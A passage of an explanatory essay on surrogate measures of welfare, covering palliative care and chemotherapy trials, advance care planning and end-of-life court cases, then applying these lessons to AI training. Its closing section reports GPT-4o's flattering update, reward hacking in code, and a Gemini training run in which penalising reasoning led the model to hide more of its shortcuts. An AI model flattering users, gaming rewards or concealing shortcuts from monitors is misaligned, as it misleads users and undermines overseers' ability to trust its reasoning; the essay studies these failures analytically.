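| France, 2024 (EPIC) | Pancreas, bile duct, stomach and oesophagus | 470 | 7.0 v 8.6 months | 1.04 (0.86 to 1.26) |

The Mexican result appears to confirm Temel's but is fragile. Allende, Turcott and colleagues (2024), in *Early Incorporation to Palliative Care (EPC)*, report that nine patients in the usual-care group never had chemotherapy, against three in the palliative care group, and that these twelve survived for a median of about a month. After adjustment for this, the survival benefit was no longer significant (p = 0.075). That adjustment could overcorrect, since support from the palliative team may have enabled some patients to start chemotherapy. But the trial found no improvement in quality of life, anxiety or depression, so it does not support the idea that patients live longer because they feel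 better.

EPIC, the largest of the four trials, took place at 19 hospitals. Adenis (2024), in *Early palliative care and overall survival in patients with metastatic upper gastrointestinal cancers*, reports no difference in survival, and the confidence interval excludes a benefit close to the size of Temel's. The comparison was somewhat diluted because only 68% of the early group had all their planned visits, and 57 of the 237 patients in the other group saw a palliative care team at some point (Adenis, Da Silva and colleagues, *Early palliative care for patients with metastatic upper gastrointestinal cancers*, 2023 conference abstract). Leaving out the patients who departed most from the plan made little difference to the result.

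If the treatment were equally effective in all four trials, chance alone would make their results differ this much only about one time in a hundred. The type of cancer isn't an obvious explanation, because the Beijing trial also enrolled people with stomach and oesophageal cancer. But the care it offered was different. *Early Interdisciplinary Supportive Care in Patients With Previously Untreated Metastatic Esophagogastric Cancer* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2021) describes a team that included dietitians and psychologists, and people with these cancers often struggle to eat. Some versions of early supportive care may well lengthen life, but the single-hospital trials may also have shown a benefit by chance. A general survival benefit from palliative care hasn't been established.

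None of these trials found that adding palliative care shortened life, and EPIC's results make an increase of more than about 26% in the death rate unlikely. However, patients in both groups could have cancer treatment, so the trials don't show that a patient can give up chemotherapy without losing time. The retired teacher would still have to choose between six good months and ten hard ones.

The evidence on quality of life is broader but not very strong. Creangă-Murariu, Froicu and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, found benefits in 32 of 41 randomised trials. A Korean trial of 144 patients, *Early Integrated Palliative Care in Patients With Advanced Cancer*, found better quality of life at 18 months but not at 12 or 24, so the improvement could easily be due to chance. In September 2026 Gafer, Maddocks and colleagues, in *The context, components and mechanisms of action for early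 and/or integrated palliative care*, reported that 36 of 46 trial papers had problems with blinding, which can inflate patients' ratings. They also reported that only seven studies followed patients for more than a year.

Newer trials mostly test how to deliver palliative care. In one, described in *Highlights of ASCO 2024*, 1,250 people with lung cancer had equivalent quality of life whether they saw the palliative care clinician by video or in person. Such trials can't show whether palliative care affects survival, because every group receives it.

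### Chemotherapy in the last months

If comfort care doesn't shorten patients' lives, the next question is whether late chemotherapy lengthens them. Prigerson and colleagues (2015), in *Chemotherapy Use, Performance Status, and Quality of Life at the End of Life*, followed 312 people whose cancer had spread and had progressed after at least one course of chemotherapy. About half were on chemotherapy when the study began, typically four months before they died. After each patient died, a caregiver rated the patient's physical and mental distress in the final week.

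Among patients who had symptoms but could still walk about freely, those on chemotherapy had about a third of the odds of a better final week compared with those not on it (odds ratio 0.35, 0.17 to 0.75). Among sicker patients, chemotherapy made no clear difference. Patients on chemotherapy did not live longer, after adjustment for their fitness and where they were treated. The result attracted a lot of attention because oncologists had thought the fitter patients were most likely to benefit.

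The patients were not randomly assigned to treatment, and *Chemotherapy use and quality of life in cancer patients at the end of life* notes that those on chemotherapy were younger, better educated and more often treated at academic hospitals. They may also have been people who wanted to fight the disease to the end and would have had a harder last week even without chemotherapy. The analysis adjusted for intensive care, which removes part of this problem, but attitudes to dying are hard to adjust for.

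The study's results also cover only the patients who died while it was running, out of about 660 who enrolled, so they would leave out any patients who outlived the study because chemotherapy worked well for them. And the final week is a small part of the time that matters. On a hedonist view, three months with less pain could easily outweigh a worse last week.

Randomised trials have found more benefit from chemotherapy, at least earlier in the disease. *Gemcitabine plus best supportive care (BSC) vs BSC in inoperable non-small cell lung cancer* (Anderson, 2000) used quality of life as its main endpoint and found that it improved with gemcitabine, while fewer patients needed radiotherapy for symptoms. MDedge's *Delaying palliative chemo may improve QoL without affecting survival for asymptomatic patients* describes a meta-analysis of five studies, four of them randomised, in which waiting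 for symptoms before starting chemotherapy seemed to spare patients some suffering without shortening their lives. Both results make sense if chemotherapy helps mainly by relieving symptoms, since patients without symptoms would get only the side effects.

Charles Blanke and Erik Fromme, two doctors who wrote a commentary on Prigerson's study, opposed a ban on chemotherapy near death. For patients whom the oncologist expects to die within six months, they proposed instead that "the default should be no active treatment", as quoted in ecancer's *Chemotherapy and quality of life at the end of life*. One observational study can't support a default that strong, but it is a good reason to tell patients that late chemotherapy may well not help, and to ask what they hope to get from it.

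### Asking in advance

Many people near death are unconscious or confused and can't say what treatment they want. Advance care planning is meant to solve this by having people think about what treatment they would want, choose a health care proxy and record their wishes while they are still well enough. Medicare pays doctors for these conversations and has used them as a measure of quality.

Morrison, Meier and Arnold (2021), in *What’s Wrong With Advance Care Planning?*, argue that it doesn't work. All three are palliative care specialists, and they set out eight things that must go right:

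1. Patients can say what they value and which treatments would fit in imagined future situations.
2. Clinicians can draw this out of them.
3. Someone writes it down.
4. The document or proxy is available when the patient loses capacity, and the patient hasn't changed their mind.
5. The proxy decides as the patient would have.
6. Clinicians read the document and discuss it with the proxy.
7. They honour the wishes.
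8. The health system provides the care that the wishes require.

If each of the eight steps independently succeeded 90% of the time, all eight would succeed in only 43% of cases. The first and fourth steps are probably the weakest. Someone who writes "no machines" at 60 may be thinking of years on a ventilator, but the decision at 75 may be whether to spend three days on one to recover from pneumonia. Instructions specific enough to guide doctors will often describe the wrong situation, but doctors have to guess how to apply instructions broad enough to cover every situation, such as "no heroic measures".

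Morrison and colleagues cite five large randomised trials in people with cancer, heart failure and other serious illnesses, in older primary care patients, and in 12,479 nursing home residents. None found a meaningful difference in patients' quality of life, their use of health care or whether care matched their goals. A completed form is in effect a surrogate endpoint for care that follows the patient's wishes, and it appears to be a poor one. It can also do harm, as when some overwhelmed hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic followed written documents instead of talking to patients or their proxies.

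Researchers disagree about how much patients' preferences change. A 2014 review by Auriemma and colleagues found that most patients' wishes stayed the same over time, especially among the seriously ill. A newer review, *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, collected 25 studies of change, but in ten of them patients had advance care planning between measurements. Some of those patients may have changed their minds because they learned what a treatment involved, which planning is meant to help them do. Even if 80% of patients never change their minds, a doctor reading an old document can't tell whether a particular patient is among the other 20%.

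Rebecca Sudore, Susan Hickman and Anne Walling wrote the best-known reply. GeriPal, a podcast on geriatrics and palliative care, recommends reading it alongside the original. Defenders say that planning has moved on from filling in forms to preparing patients and proxies for decisions they can't foresee, and that it should also be judged by whether it spares families distress. They add that planning may be necessary for good care but not sufficient. It is also hard to measure whether care matched a patient's goals. In *Leveraging the electronic health record to identify delivery of goal-concordant care*, researchers had to read 109 patients' notes and sort their goals into comfort, function, longer life or "unclear". If goals aren't recorded properly, studies could miss a real benefit of planning.

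A trial by Detering and colleagues (2010) also supports the defenders. It randomised 309 older patients at a Melbourne hospital to planning led by trained staff or to usual care. Among the 56 who died within six months, doctors knew and followed the wishes of 86% of those who had planned and 30% of the others. Bereaved relatives of those who had planned also had less anxiety and depression. The patients were already in hospital and many died soon afterwards, so their plans had little time to go out of date. The result is compatible with Morrison's argument, because planning may work when the decision is close and fail when it is years away.

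Recent trials have been less encouraging. Wolff and colleagues (2025) tested planning in US primary care practices. More patients recorded their wishes, but those who were seriously ill and died were more likely to have had burdensome treatment near the end. Morrison and colleagues would rather train clinicians to have good conversations when a real decision arises, but this has also proved difficult. Curtis and colleagues (2023) tested prompting hospital doctors to discuss goals in a trial of 2,512 seriously ill patients. Doctors recorded a discussion for 34.5% of patients with the prompt and 30.4% without it, a gain hardly larger than SUPPORT's nurses achieved three decades earlier.

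Both sides support choosing a proxy, who can respond to situations nobody predicted. But when Shalowitz and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies that asked patients and their proxies about the same imagined treatments, the proxies gave the patient's answer only about two-thirds of the time. Proxies also depend on what doctors tell them, as Darryl Young's case in Newark suggests.

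## Disputes over who decides when to stop prolonging life

A proxy can speak for a patient, but doctors, judges and other relatives don't always accept the proxy's decision. People who agree that a patient will never wake up may still disagree about whether keeping the patient alive does any good, or about who should decide.

Courts use two main standards. Under substituted judgement, the decision-maker tries to choose as the patient would have chosen. Under best interests, they choose whatever is best for the patient, which requires some view of what makes a life go well. The retired teacher with advanced cancer wanted above all to see her grandson graduate. If she became too confused to decide about chemotherapy, someone applying substituted judgement would choose it for her. Someone applying best interests could refuse it because they judged that four extra months weren't worth the sickness.

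### Nancy Cruzan

In January 1983 Nancy Cruzan, aged 25, crashed her car in Missouri. Paramedics restarted her heart, but her brain had gone without oxygen for an estimated 12 to 14 minutes. She remained in a vegetative state, with reflexes but no significant sign of awareness. She could breathe unaided, and with food and water through a tube in her stomach she might have lived another thirty years. Her parents asked the state hospital to stop the feeding, but staff refused without a court's approval.

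Her parents argued that she would have refused it. About a year before the crash, she had told a housemate that she wouldn't want to live as a "vegetable", and would want to go on only if she could live "at least halfway normally". Competent adults may refuse treatment, and her parents thought she shouldn't lose that right just because she could no longer speak. Missouri's best answer was that she had never mentioned feeding tubes, and that nobody could reverse the decision if her parents had misjudged her.

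A trial judge agreed with the parents, but Missouri's Supreme Court reversed the ruling. In *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990), the US Supreme Court upheld the state court's decision 5–4. The majority held that a state may require "clear and convincing" evidence of the patient's own wishes, a stricter standard than showing that she probably would have refused. A state may also decline to judge the quality of her life. The majority accepted that the Cruzans were loving parents, but noted that relatives may not want to watch such a life continue and that the patient might have felt differently.

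The majority defended the high standard partly by comparing the two possible mistakes. If doctors wrongly continue feeding, new evidence or a medical advance may still allow the mistake to be corrected, but a wrongful death can't be reversed. If a judge thinks there is an 80% chance that a patient would refuse feeding, continuing it makes sense only if wrongly ending a life is more than four times as bad as wrongly prolonging one. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, argued that both mistakes are irrevocable for the patient, because a later decision to respect her wishes can't undo the harm of the years in between.

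Few people leave the kind of evidence that Missouri wanted. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who joined the majority, cited a 1988 survey in which 56% of people had told relatives what they would want in an irreversible coma, but only 15% had put it in a living will. She thought the Constitution might well require states to respect a proxy the patient had appointed.

Publicity about the case then happened to reach former colleagues who had known Nancy by her married name, and they remembered similar conversations. Her parents met the strict standard only because of this new evidence. Missouri withdrew from the case, and a judge allowed her parents to stop the feeding. She died on 26 December 1990.

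### Helga Wanglie

Miles's *Informed Demand for Non-Beneficial Medical Treatment* describes a case in which a Minneapolis hospital wanted to stop treating a patient against her family's wishes. Helga Wanglie, aged 85, entered Hennepin County Medical Center with breathing trouble on 1 January 1990, and doctors there put her on a respirator. At first she recognised her family and sometimes showed discomfort. In May, after she had moved to a long-term care hospital, her heart stopped. Doctors restarted it, but she remained unconscious. When one of them suggested withdrawing life support, her family had her transferred back to the medical centre.

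Doctors there concluded that the respirator couldn't benefit her because it couldn't heal her lungs and she would never again be aware of being alive. They also objected to providing treatment they considered inappropriate only because a family demanded it. A lawyer for the county told the court that continuing treatment was "not in this patient's personal or medical interest", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hospital Asks Court to OK Turning Off Respirator*.

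Her husband Oliver, a retired lawyer of 87, hoped for a miracle. The family said that she wouldn't be better off dead and that doctors shouldn't play God. Oliver first told doctors that she had never said what she would want, but later said she had consistently wanted a respirator in such a condition. The strongest argument for the family was that the respirator was keeping her alive, as it was meant to, so the claim that it did her no good was a judgement about the value of her life, not a medical finding.

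In February 1991 the hospital's lawyers asked a county court to appoint an independent conservator to decide in place of the family. Fenella Rouse, who ran a New York group that followed right-to-die cases, told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that the case was unprecedented and that a court would rarely replace a family unless it was acting in bad faith. That July the judge found that Oliver was the best person to decide for his wife, who died three days later.

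According to the Center for Practical Bioethics' *The Case of Helga Wanglie*, the hospital wanted to know whether doctors must provide treatment they consider unbeneficial. The judge ruled only on who should be guardian, so she left that question open. Oliver's changing account of his wife's wishes would probably have failed Missouri's test, but he didn't have to pass it. In both cases, the burden of proof fell on whoever wanted to stop treatment.

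### Charlie Gard

Charlie Gard, born in August 2016, had a rare inherited disease that left his cells short of energy. By early 2017 he was deaf, had severe epilepsy, and couldn't move his arms or legs or breathe unaided. Great Ormond Street Hospital in London asked the High Court to rule that withdrawing ventilation would be lawful. His parents wanted to take him to the United States for nucleoside therapy, which nobody had tried on his form of the disease, even in mice. They had raised about £1.2 million from the public.

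Charlie Gard's parents and the hospital agreed about more than the publicity suggested. The High Court's *Great Ormond Street Hospital v Yates & Ors* (2017) records his mother as saying, "We would not fight for the quality of life he has now." The hospital had been preparing to try the experimental therapy in January, before his seizures got worse. The American doctor who offered it accepted that it was very unlikely to help, but said that in the United States he would provide it if the parents wanted it and could pay.

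The parents' best argument was that Charlie had little to lose. He would die without treatment, and even a small chance of real improvement might justify three more months on a ventilator. The American doctor thought a three-month trial would be enough, and the only side effect seen so far was diarrhoea. The hospital replied that the therapy couldn't repair his brain, and that he could probably feel pain from the ventilation and suctioning that kept him alive. A nurse who had spent more than 200 hours at his bedside said it was impossible to know whether he felt pain, pleasure or comfort.

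In April 2017 Mr Justice Francis ruled for the hospital. English courts decide such cases by the child's best interests, emotional as well as medical, starting from a strong presumption in favour of prolonging life. The judge found that the therapy had no prospect of benefiting Charlie. At best it would leave him in a condition that his parents thought not worth sustaining.

On appeal, the parents argued that a court should overrule parents only if their choice risks significant harm to the child. *Defining the Limits of Parental Authority* (Auckland and Goold) examines this test. Under the best interests test, a judge can overrule a reasonable choice because another seems slightly better. Under the parents' test, a family could try a treatment that was unlikely to work, as long as it was also unlikely to cause the child significant harm. The Court of Appeal kept the best interests test,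 and added that the parents' plan would have caused Charlie significant harm anyway. The European Court of Human Rights also rejected the parents' case. In July, the High Court (2017) recorded that the parents now accepted that his life couldn't be improved. He died on 28 July.

The best interests standard is hardest to apply to a patient like Charlie, who had never been able to form a view about his own life. The judge had to consider the question from the child's "assumed point of view", with almost no evidence of what that was. Outsiders also tend to underrate life with a disability, as the emergency staff did when they imagined living with a spinal cord injury. English judges have long known this, and Lord Donaldson wrote in a 1991 case that even very severely disabled people can find life rewarding when it seems intolerable to others.

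### How well relatives predict a patient's choice

Substituted judgement avoids imposing an outsider's view of welfare, but it requires the proxy to guess correctly what the patient would want. In the 16 studies that Shalowitz and colleagues reviewed in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006), proxies were right only about two-thirds of the time. Proxies chosen by the patient were no more accurate than other relatives, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

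A simple rule could sometimes do better. If 80% of patients with some condition would refuse a treatment, a doctor who assumed that all of them would refuse it would be right 80% of the time. Researchers have proposed a statistical model that would use this idea to predict a patient's choice from those of similar people. But such a model would tend to be wrong about people with unusual wishes, for whom a relative's knowledge matters most.

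It isn't clear how much patients care whether others predict their wishes accurately. In some surveys, most said they would prefer the method that best predicted their wishes, even if another was less stressful for their families. But when Puchalski and colleagues (2000) asked patients from SUPPORT and a related study who should decide about resuscitation if they couldn't, more than 70% preferred to leave the decision to their family and doctor rather than have their own stated wishes followed. A relative who chooses differently than such a patient would have hasn't necessarily let the patient down.

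### Recent English cases

For adults, English law combines the two standards. The decision-maker must act in the patient's best interests, but must also consider how the patient would probably feel about the treatment. The outcome then depends largely on how much weight a judge gives to the patient's values.

In August 2025 the Court of Protection, which handles cases about adults who can't decide for themselves, refused to let a hospital stop feeding a man known as YD, who was in a permanent vegetative state. Inner Temple Library's *There are more things in heaven and earth that are dreamt of* (2025) describes the case as an example of how a patient's beliefs and values can make treatment worthwhile even when the medical outlook is hopeless. But those values don't automatically prevail. Hempsons' *Testing the limits of best interests* describes the case of a woman known as QM, whose pain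 was getting worse. The same judge accepted that stopping treatment would conflict with her beliefs but also considered her wider interests.

Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *The Court of Protection, medical treatment, and challenges to received wisdom* (2026) reports on a 60-year-old woman known as RFA, who was still only minimally conscious after five years. She couldn't speak or signal yes or no, but she wasn't in pain, followed her husband and daughter with her eyes, and responded to music by Robbie Williams. Mr Justice McKendrick decided "by a fine margin" that feeding should continue, because she still had some contact with the family and art she had cherished. The Solicitors Journal's *NHS North East London ICB v FHR* reports that earlier in the year he had ruled the other way about a 28-year-old man with a severe brain injury.

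The judge was wary of relatives' evidence that RFA would have wanted to live, because a healthy person could hardly have imagined her condition. He said that a family's memory of someone as a fighter doesn't show she would be content to depend on carers for everything without being able to say yes or no. The same doubt applies when healthy people say they would rather die, as Nancy Cruzan did.

Another recent dispute was about whether a court should hear such cases at all. Robert Barnor, aged 68, suffered severe brain damage from a series of strokes in 2025 and needed dialysis. In January 2026 his dialysis line failed. The hospital decided not to insert a new long-term line, and told his family that this was a clinical decision and that he would probably die within days. The family believed he had been showing signs of improvement. A judge refused to let his daughter bring a case, but the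 Court of Appeal overturned that decision. Barnor died on the morning of the new hearing, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Townsend (Appellant) v Epsom and St Helier University Hospitals NHS Trust (Respondent)* (2026).

In its judgment that March, the Court of Appeal said there was no exception for clinical decisions. If everyone agrees that treatment is no longer in the patient's interests, doctors can stop it without going to court, as the Medical Futility Blog's *UK Medical Futility / NBT / PIT Disputes* (2026) explains. If discussion and mediation fail, the dispute should go to the Court of Protection.

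In *Townsend v Epsom and St Helier University Hospitals NHS Trust* (2026), 39 Essex Chambers expects the ruling to bring many more cases to court and says it is unclear how it fits with a 2017 Supreme Court decision. Under that decision, judges can choose only among the options available to the patient, so a family might win a hearing and still find no doctor willing to provide the treatment. The Supreme Court is due to hear the hospital's appeal on 12 and 13 January 2027.

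### The Texas procedure

In the United States, *Cruzan* still lets each state choose its own standard of proof. Delaware and Illinois legalised assisted dying in 2025, but only for terminally ill adults who can make the decision themselves. Those patients judge their own welfare, so the laws don't cover someone in Nancy Cruzan's condition.

Texas has a procedure for cases like Helga Wanglie's, in which a family wants treatment that doctors think inappropriate. Under a 1999 law, the hospital's ethics committee reviews the doctor's refusal while life support continues. If the committee agrees with the doctor, the hospital must help the family look for another hospital willing to take the patient. If none is found within a set period, the original hospital may stop treatment unless a court grants more time.

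The search for another hospital is a rough check on the decision to stop treatment. If no other hospital will accept the patient, that decision is less likely to reflect one doctor's unusual views. But other hospitals may refuse because they lack beds or worry about the cost, and the committee belongs to the hospital whose decision it is reviewing. In 2019 a hospital in Fort Worth used the procedure to try to end ventilation for Tinslee Lewis, a baby whose doctors believed she was suffering with no hope of improvement. Her mother sued, the courts stopped the hospital from ending treatment, and Tinslee went home in 2022.

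The legislature's changes to the law took effect in September 2023. Families now get 7 days' notice of the committee meeting instead of 48 hours, according to the Texas Hospital Association, and the period for finding another hospital has risen from 10 days to 25. The committee must consider the patient's well-being but may not judge the patient's quality of life or take disability into account. Hospitals must report how they use the procedure, and these reports should eventually show how often they stop treatment against a family's wishes.

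The ban on judging quality of life should protect disabled patients from prejudice, but it is hard to apply. A committee can still conclude that a treatment is painful or won't work. But Helga Wanglie's respirator worked, and her doctors' main objection was that being kept alive while unconscious did not benefit her. That is a judgement about quality of life, so a Texas committee that followed the rule strictly could hardly use it as a reason to stop treatment.

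### The Liverpool Care Pathway

The Liverpool Care Pathway aimed for comfort instead of survival, but ran into some of the same problems as the survival targets for transplant programmes. Doctors and nurses developed it in the late 1990s to bring hospice-style care to people dying in hospital. It prompted staff to relieve pain and distress, stop drugs and tests that no longer helped, and consider whether the patient still needed fluids through a tube. The government's 2008 strategy for end-of-life care recommended it, and local payment schemes later rewarded hospitals for using it.

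Reports then emerged that staff were wrongly denying food and water to patients on the pathway. In January 2013 a health minister commissioned an independent review, led by Julia Neuberger, a rabbi and member of the House of Lords. That July the review recommended phasing out the pathway within 6 to 12 months, according to the UK government's *The Liverpool Care Pathway should be replaced* (2013).

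Neuberger had no doubt that "in the right hands" the Liverpool Care Pathway supported good care. But Hawkes (2013), in *Liverpool care pathway is scrapped after review finds it was not well used*, reports that poorly trained staff too often treated its advice as rigid instructions. In some places it became a box-ticking exercise. Hospitals were paid for using the pathway whether or not their patients were comfortable, so a hospital could meet its target while giving poor care.

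Using the pathway safely also depended on recognising who was dying, which doctors often can't do reliably. If staff wrongly believe that a patient has only days to live and they give her sedatives and stop her fluids, she may become drowsy and dehydrated, which would seem to confirm that she is dying. Regular reassessment is supposed to catch such errors, but it works only if staff are prepared to change their minds.

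The review found bad care but did not establish that the pathway itself had shortened lives. Many families suspected that it had, and Neuberger reported their suspicion with the words "whether true or not". According to Living and Dying Well's *More care, less pathway*, the panel said that a lack of evidence made it hard to tell whether such pathways directly caused the harms people blamed on them. Finding out would have required comparing patients on the pathway with similar patients who were not, some of whom would also have received poor care.

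A randomised trial that Costantini and colleagues published a few months later didn't settle the question either. It compared Italian hospital wards that used a version of the pathway with wards that didn't. Relatives rated the care of cancer patients who had died at 70.5 out of 100 on pathway wards and 63.0 on the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

*Ethics and end of life care* (2014) accepts that the failings were real but argues that the review drew the wrong conclusions from them. If poor training was the cause, withdrawing the pathway would not by itself fix the training, and hospitals that had used the pathway well would lose a helpful guide. The review still had good reason to oppose the payments, because they gave hospitals an incentive to put more patients on the pathway before staff knew how to use it.

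The government accepted the review's recommendations, which included ending the payments and giving each dying patient an individual care plan. In June 2014 an alliance of national health and care organisations published five priorities to replace the pathway. Under these priorities, staff should recognise when someone may be dying and keep reviewing that judgement, communicate sensitively, involve the patient and family in decisions, support the family, and agree an individual plan that covers food and drink as well as symptoms. Hospitals no longer have a single form to complete, which removes a target that was easy to meet but makes it harder to check whether dying patients are getting good care.

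## What carries over to AI goals about human welfare

Hospitals respond to scores because their income depends on them, but a score shapes an AI system more directly. In reinforcement learning, a standard way to train chatbots, a model writes several responses to a prompt, and each response receives a rating, called the reward. Developers then adjust the model so that higher-rated responses become more likely.

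A reward usually combines several signals, and their weights can change which answer training favors. Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether to stop taking a prescribed drug. A frank answer scores 8 out of 10 for accuracy and 5 for how much users like it, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If accuracy makes up 80% of the reward, the frank answer scores higher, 7.4 to 5.8. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, 7 to 6.5, and training makes the model more flattering even though nobody wanted that.

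Nobody can observe welfare during training, so developers have to reward substitutes for it. Approval is available within seconds, but users give it before they have acted on the advice. Continued use is an unreliable sign of benefit, because people also return to habits they wish they could give up. Health records cover outcomes that matter to almost everyone, but they arrive late and miss most of what makes a life go well.

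### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways a measure can stop tracking a goal. The medical cases fit some of them better than others.

Regressional failure happens when a measure is the goal plus noise, so picking the highest scores also favors lucky errors. If the true benefits of drugs and the errors in their trials both have a standard deviation of one month, a drug that beats the average by three months in its trial will have a true advantage of 1.5 months, on average. Bevacizumab is a partial example. The long delay in progression that won it approval for breast cancer was shorter in the next two trials, but those trials used other chemotherapy drugs, so luck may not be the whole explanation.

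Extremal failure occurs when pushing a measure to unusual values takes it outside the range in which it tracked the goal. Aiming for a normal blood count in kidney patients may be an example, but if the large drug doses caused the harm, and not the blood count itself, this is a causal failure.

Causal failure happens when someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link with the goal. If extra heartbeats are only a sign of damaged heart muscle, suppressing them is an example. That explains why the drugs in CAST didn't save lives, but not why they caused extra deaths. Those deaths came from a separate effect of the drugs on the heart, and none of Manheim and Garrabrant's three causal diagrams includes such an effect. Fleming and DeMets's older diagrams do, so they are more useful for thinking about side effects.

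Adversarial failure requires a second party with its own aims. One version is the "cobra effect", named after a story in which British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Surgeons who turned away risky patients to protect their published results and the Newark transplant programme are both good examples of adversarial failure.

Adrenaline for cardiac arrest fits none of the four. It raised survival, as doctors had hoped, but people disagree about how much survival with severe brain damage is worth. An AI system could likewise achieve what its developers measured and leave people disagreeing about whether anyone was better off.

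### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. In its first statement, quoted in the community forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

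The checks before release didn't stop the update. Automated tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares users given a new version with the rest, the people who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery at that stage and released the update based on users' reactions, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

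The A/B test relied on ratings, preferences and usage. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' ratings, so good ratings were expected and were poor evidence that users were better off. CAST would have had the same flaw if its investigators had counted only extra heartbeats.

OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but it is a company's early assessment of its own mistake. Several things changed at once, and the account does not compare the model with and without the new signal or estimate how many users were harmed.

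OpenAI promised to test for flattery in future and to block a release based on testers' judgement, even when A/B results look good. Letting a few testers overrule data from many users seems reasonable when the data measure the wrong thing.

### An AI system rewarded for survival

An AI can't earn a reward based on survival by flattering people. In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the "AI Clinician", a program for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours it recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. It learned from the records of about 17,000 intensive care admissions, with a reward of +100 for each patient who survived and −100 for each who died. In records from other US hospitals, death rates were lowest when the doses doctors gave happened to match the program's recommendations.

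Omer Gottesman and colleagues had warned earlier that year that comparisons like this can mislead. Suppose doctors give low doses to 800 patients with mild sepsis, of whom 5% die, and high doses to 200 patients with severe sepsis, of whom 40% die. A useless program that always recommended low doses would seem excellent, because 5% of patients died when the doctors' doses matched its recommendations and 40% died when they didn't.

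Komorowski and colleagues also used statistical weights to estimate how patients would have done under the program. This method depends heavily on the few patients whose treatment resembled the program's plan. If doctors had an 80% chance of matching its advice at each of 18 decisions over three days, only about 2% of patients would have received the whole plan.

Russell Jeter and colleagues (2019) examined the AI Clinician's recommendations for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned the best treatment. Luo and colleagues (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluations of similar programs on sepsis records. The results varied greatly with the choice of reward and evaluation method, and in some cases random treatment scored better than the trained programs. But Festor and colleagues (2022), who included some of the original developers, found that the AI Clinician made fewer hazardous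 choices than doctors in three of four scenarios. Penalizing such choices in the reward made it safer still.

Most of these criticisms concern the evidence, and a randomised trial could answer them. But a trial would not fix the reward, which gives the program +100 whether a patient recovers fully or survives with severe disability.

### Penalising the mention of shortcuts

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers read it partly to catch reward hacks, in which a model earns reward without doing the task properly. For example, a model might write code that passes the developer's tests but doesn't solve the problem.

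*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

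If those signs are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. It may not have caused the increase in shortcuts, which can also happen in ordinary training. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model.

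The result resembles a hospital recording fewer errors after it punishes staff for reporting them. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

### Randomised studies of chatbot users

To test whether chatbots help people, researchers can use much the same methods they use to test drugs. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, by Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), provides the most direct evidence on flattery, from two experiments with 1,604 people. People who received flattering responses about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those responses as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who relied on users' approval would therefore have chosen the flattering model.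 The experiments measured people's intentions, so it isn't known what happened to their relationships.

Two larger studies found that general-purpose chatbots had little effect on well-being. Luettgau and colleagues (2025) randomised 2,302 people in the UK to discuss a personal problem or a neutral topic with a chatbot. Three-quarters of those who received advice said they had followed it, but two to three weeks later their well-being had improved no more than that of people who had discussed a neutral topic. Kirk and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a model behaved as if it wanted a relationship with the user. Users became attached to it, but a month of use brought no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health.

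OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran a four-week trial in which 981 people used a chatbot through text or one of two voice styles. Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one was better than not using one.

A chatbot designed for therapy did better. Heinz and colleagues (2025) randomised 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders to use the chatbot for four weeks or join a waiting list. Depression scores fell by 6.1 points on a 27-point scale with the chatbot and by 2.6 without it. The difference is substantial, but people on the waiting list knew they were not being treated, which may have widened the gap.

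A chatbot's high test scores don't guarantee that it helps people either. Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical problems. Chatbots working alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases, but people using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 35%, no better than people using their usual sources. A developer who tested only the chatbots would have greatly overestimated how much they helped.

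### When a company can skip the test on users

Companies often judge a change to an AI product with an "eval", an automated test in which another model may grade the answers. In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Spotify researcher Schultzberg (2026) works out when a good eval result is enough to release a change without an A/B test. Schultzberg borrows the idea of trial-level surrogacy from medicine, treating the eval as the surrogate and each past product change as a trial.

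The company first chooses how much risk it will accept, say 10%. It releases a change without an A/B test if there is at most a 10% chance that the real effect is zero or negative. It drops the change if there is at most a 10% chance that the effect is positive. Otherwise it runs an A/B test.

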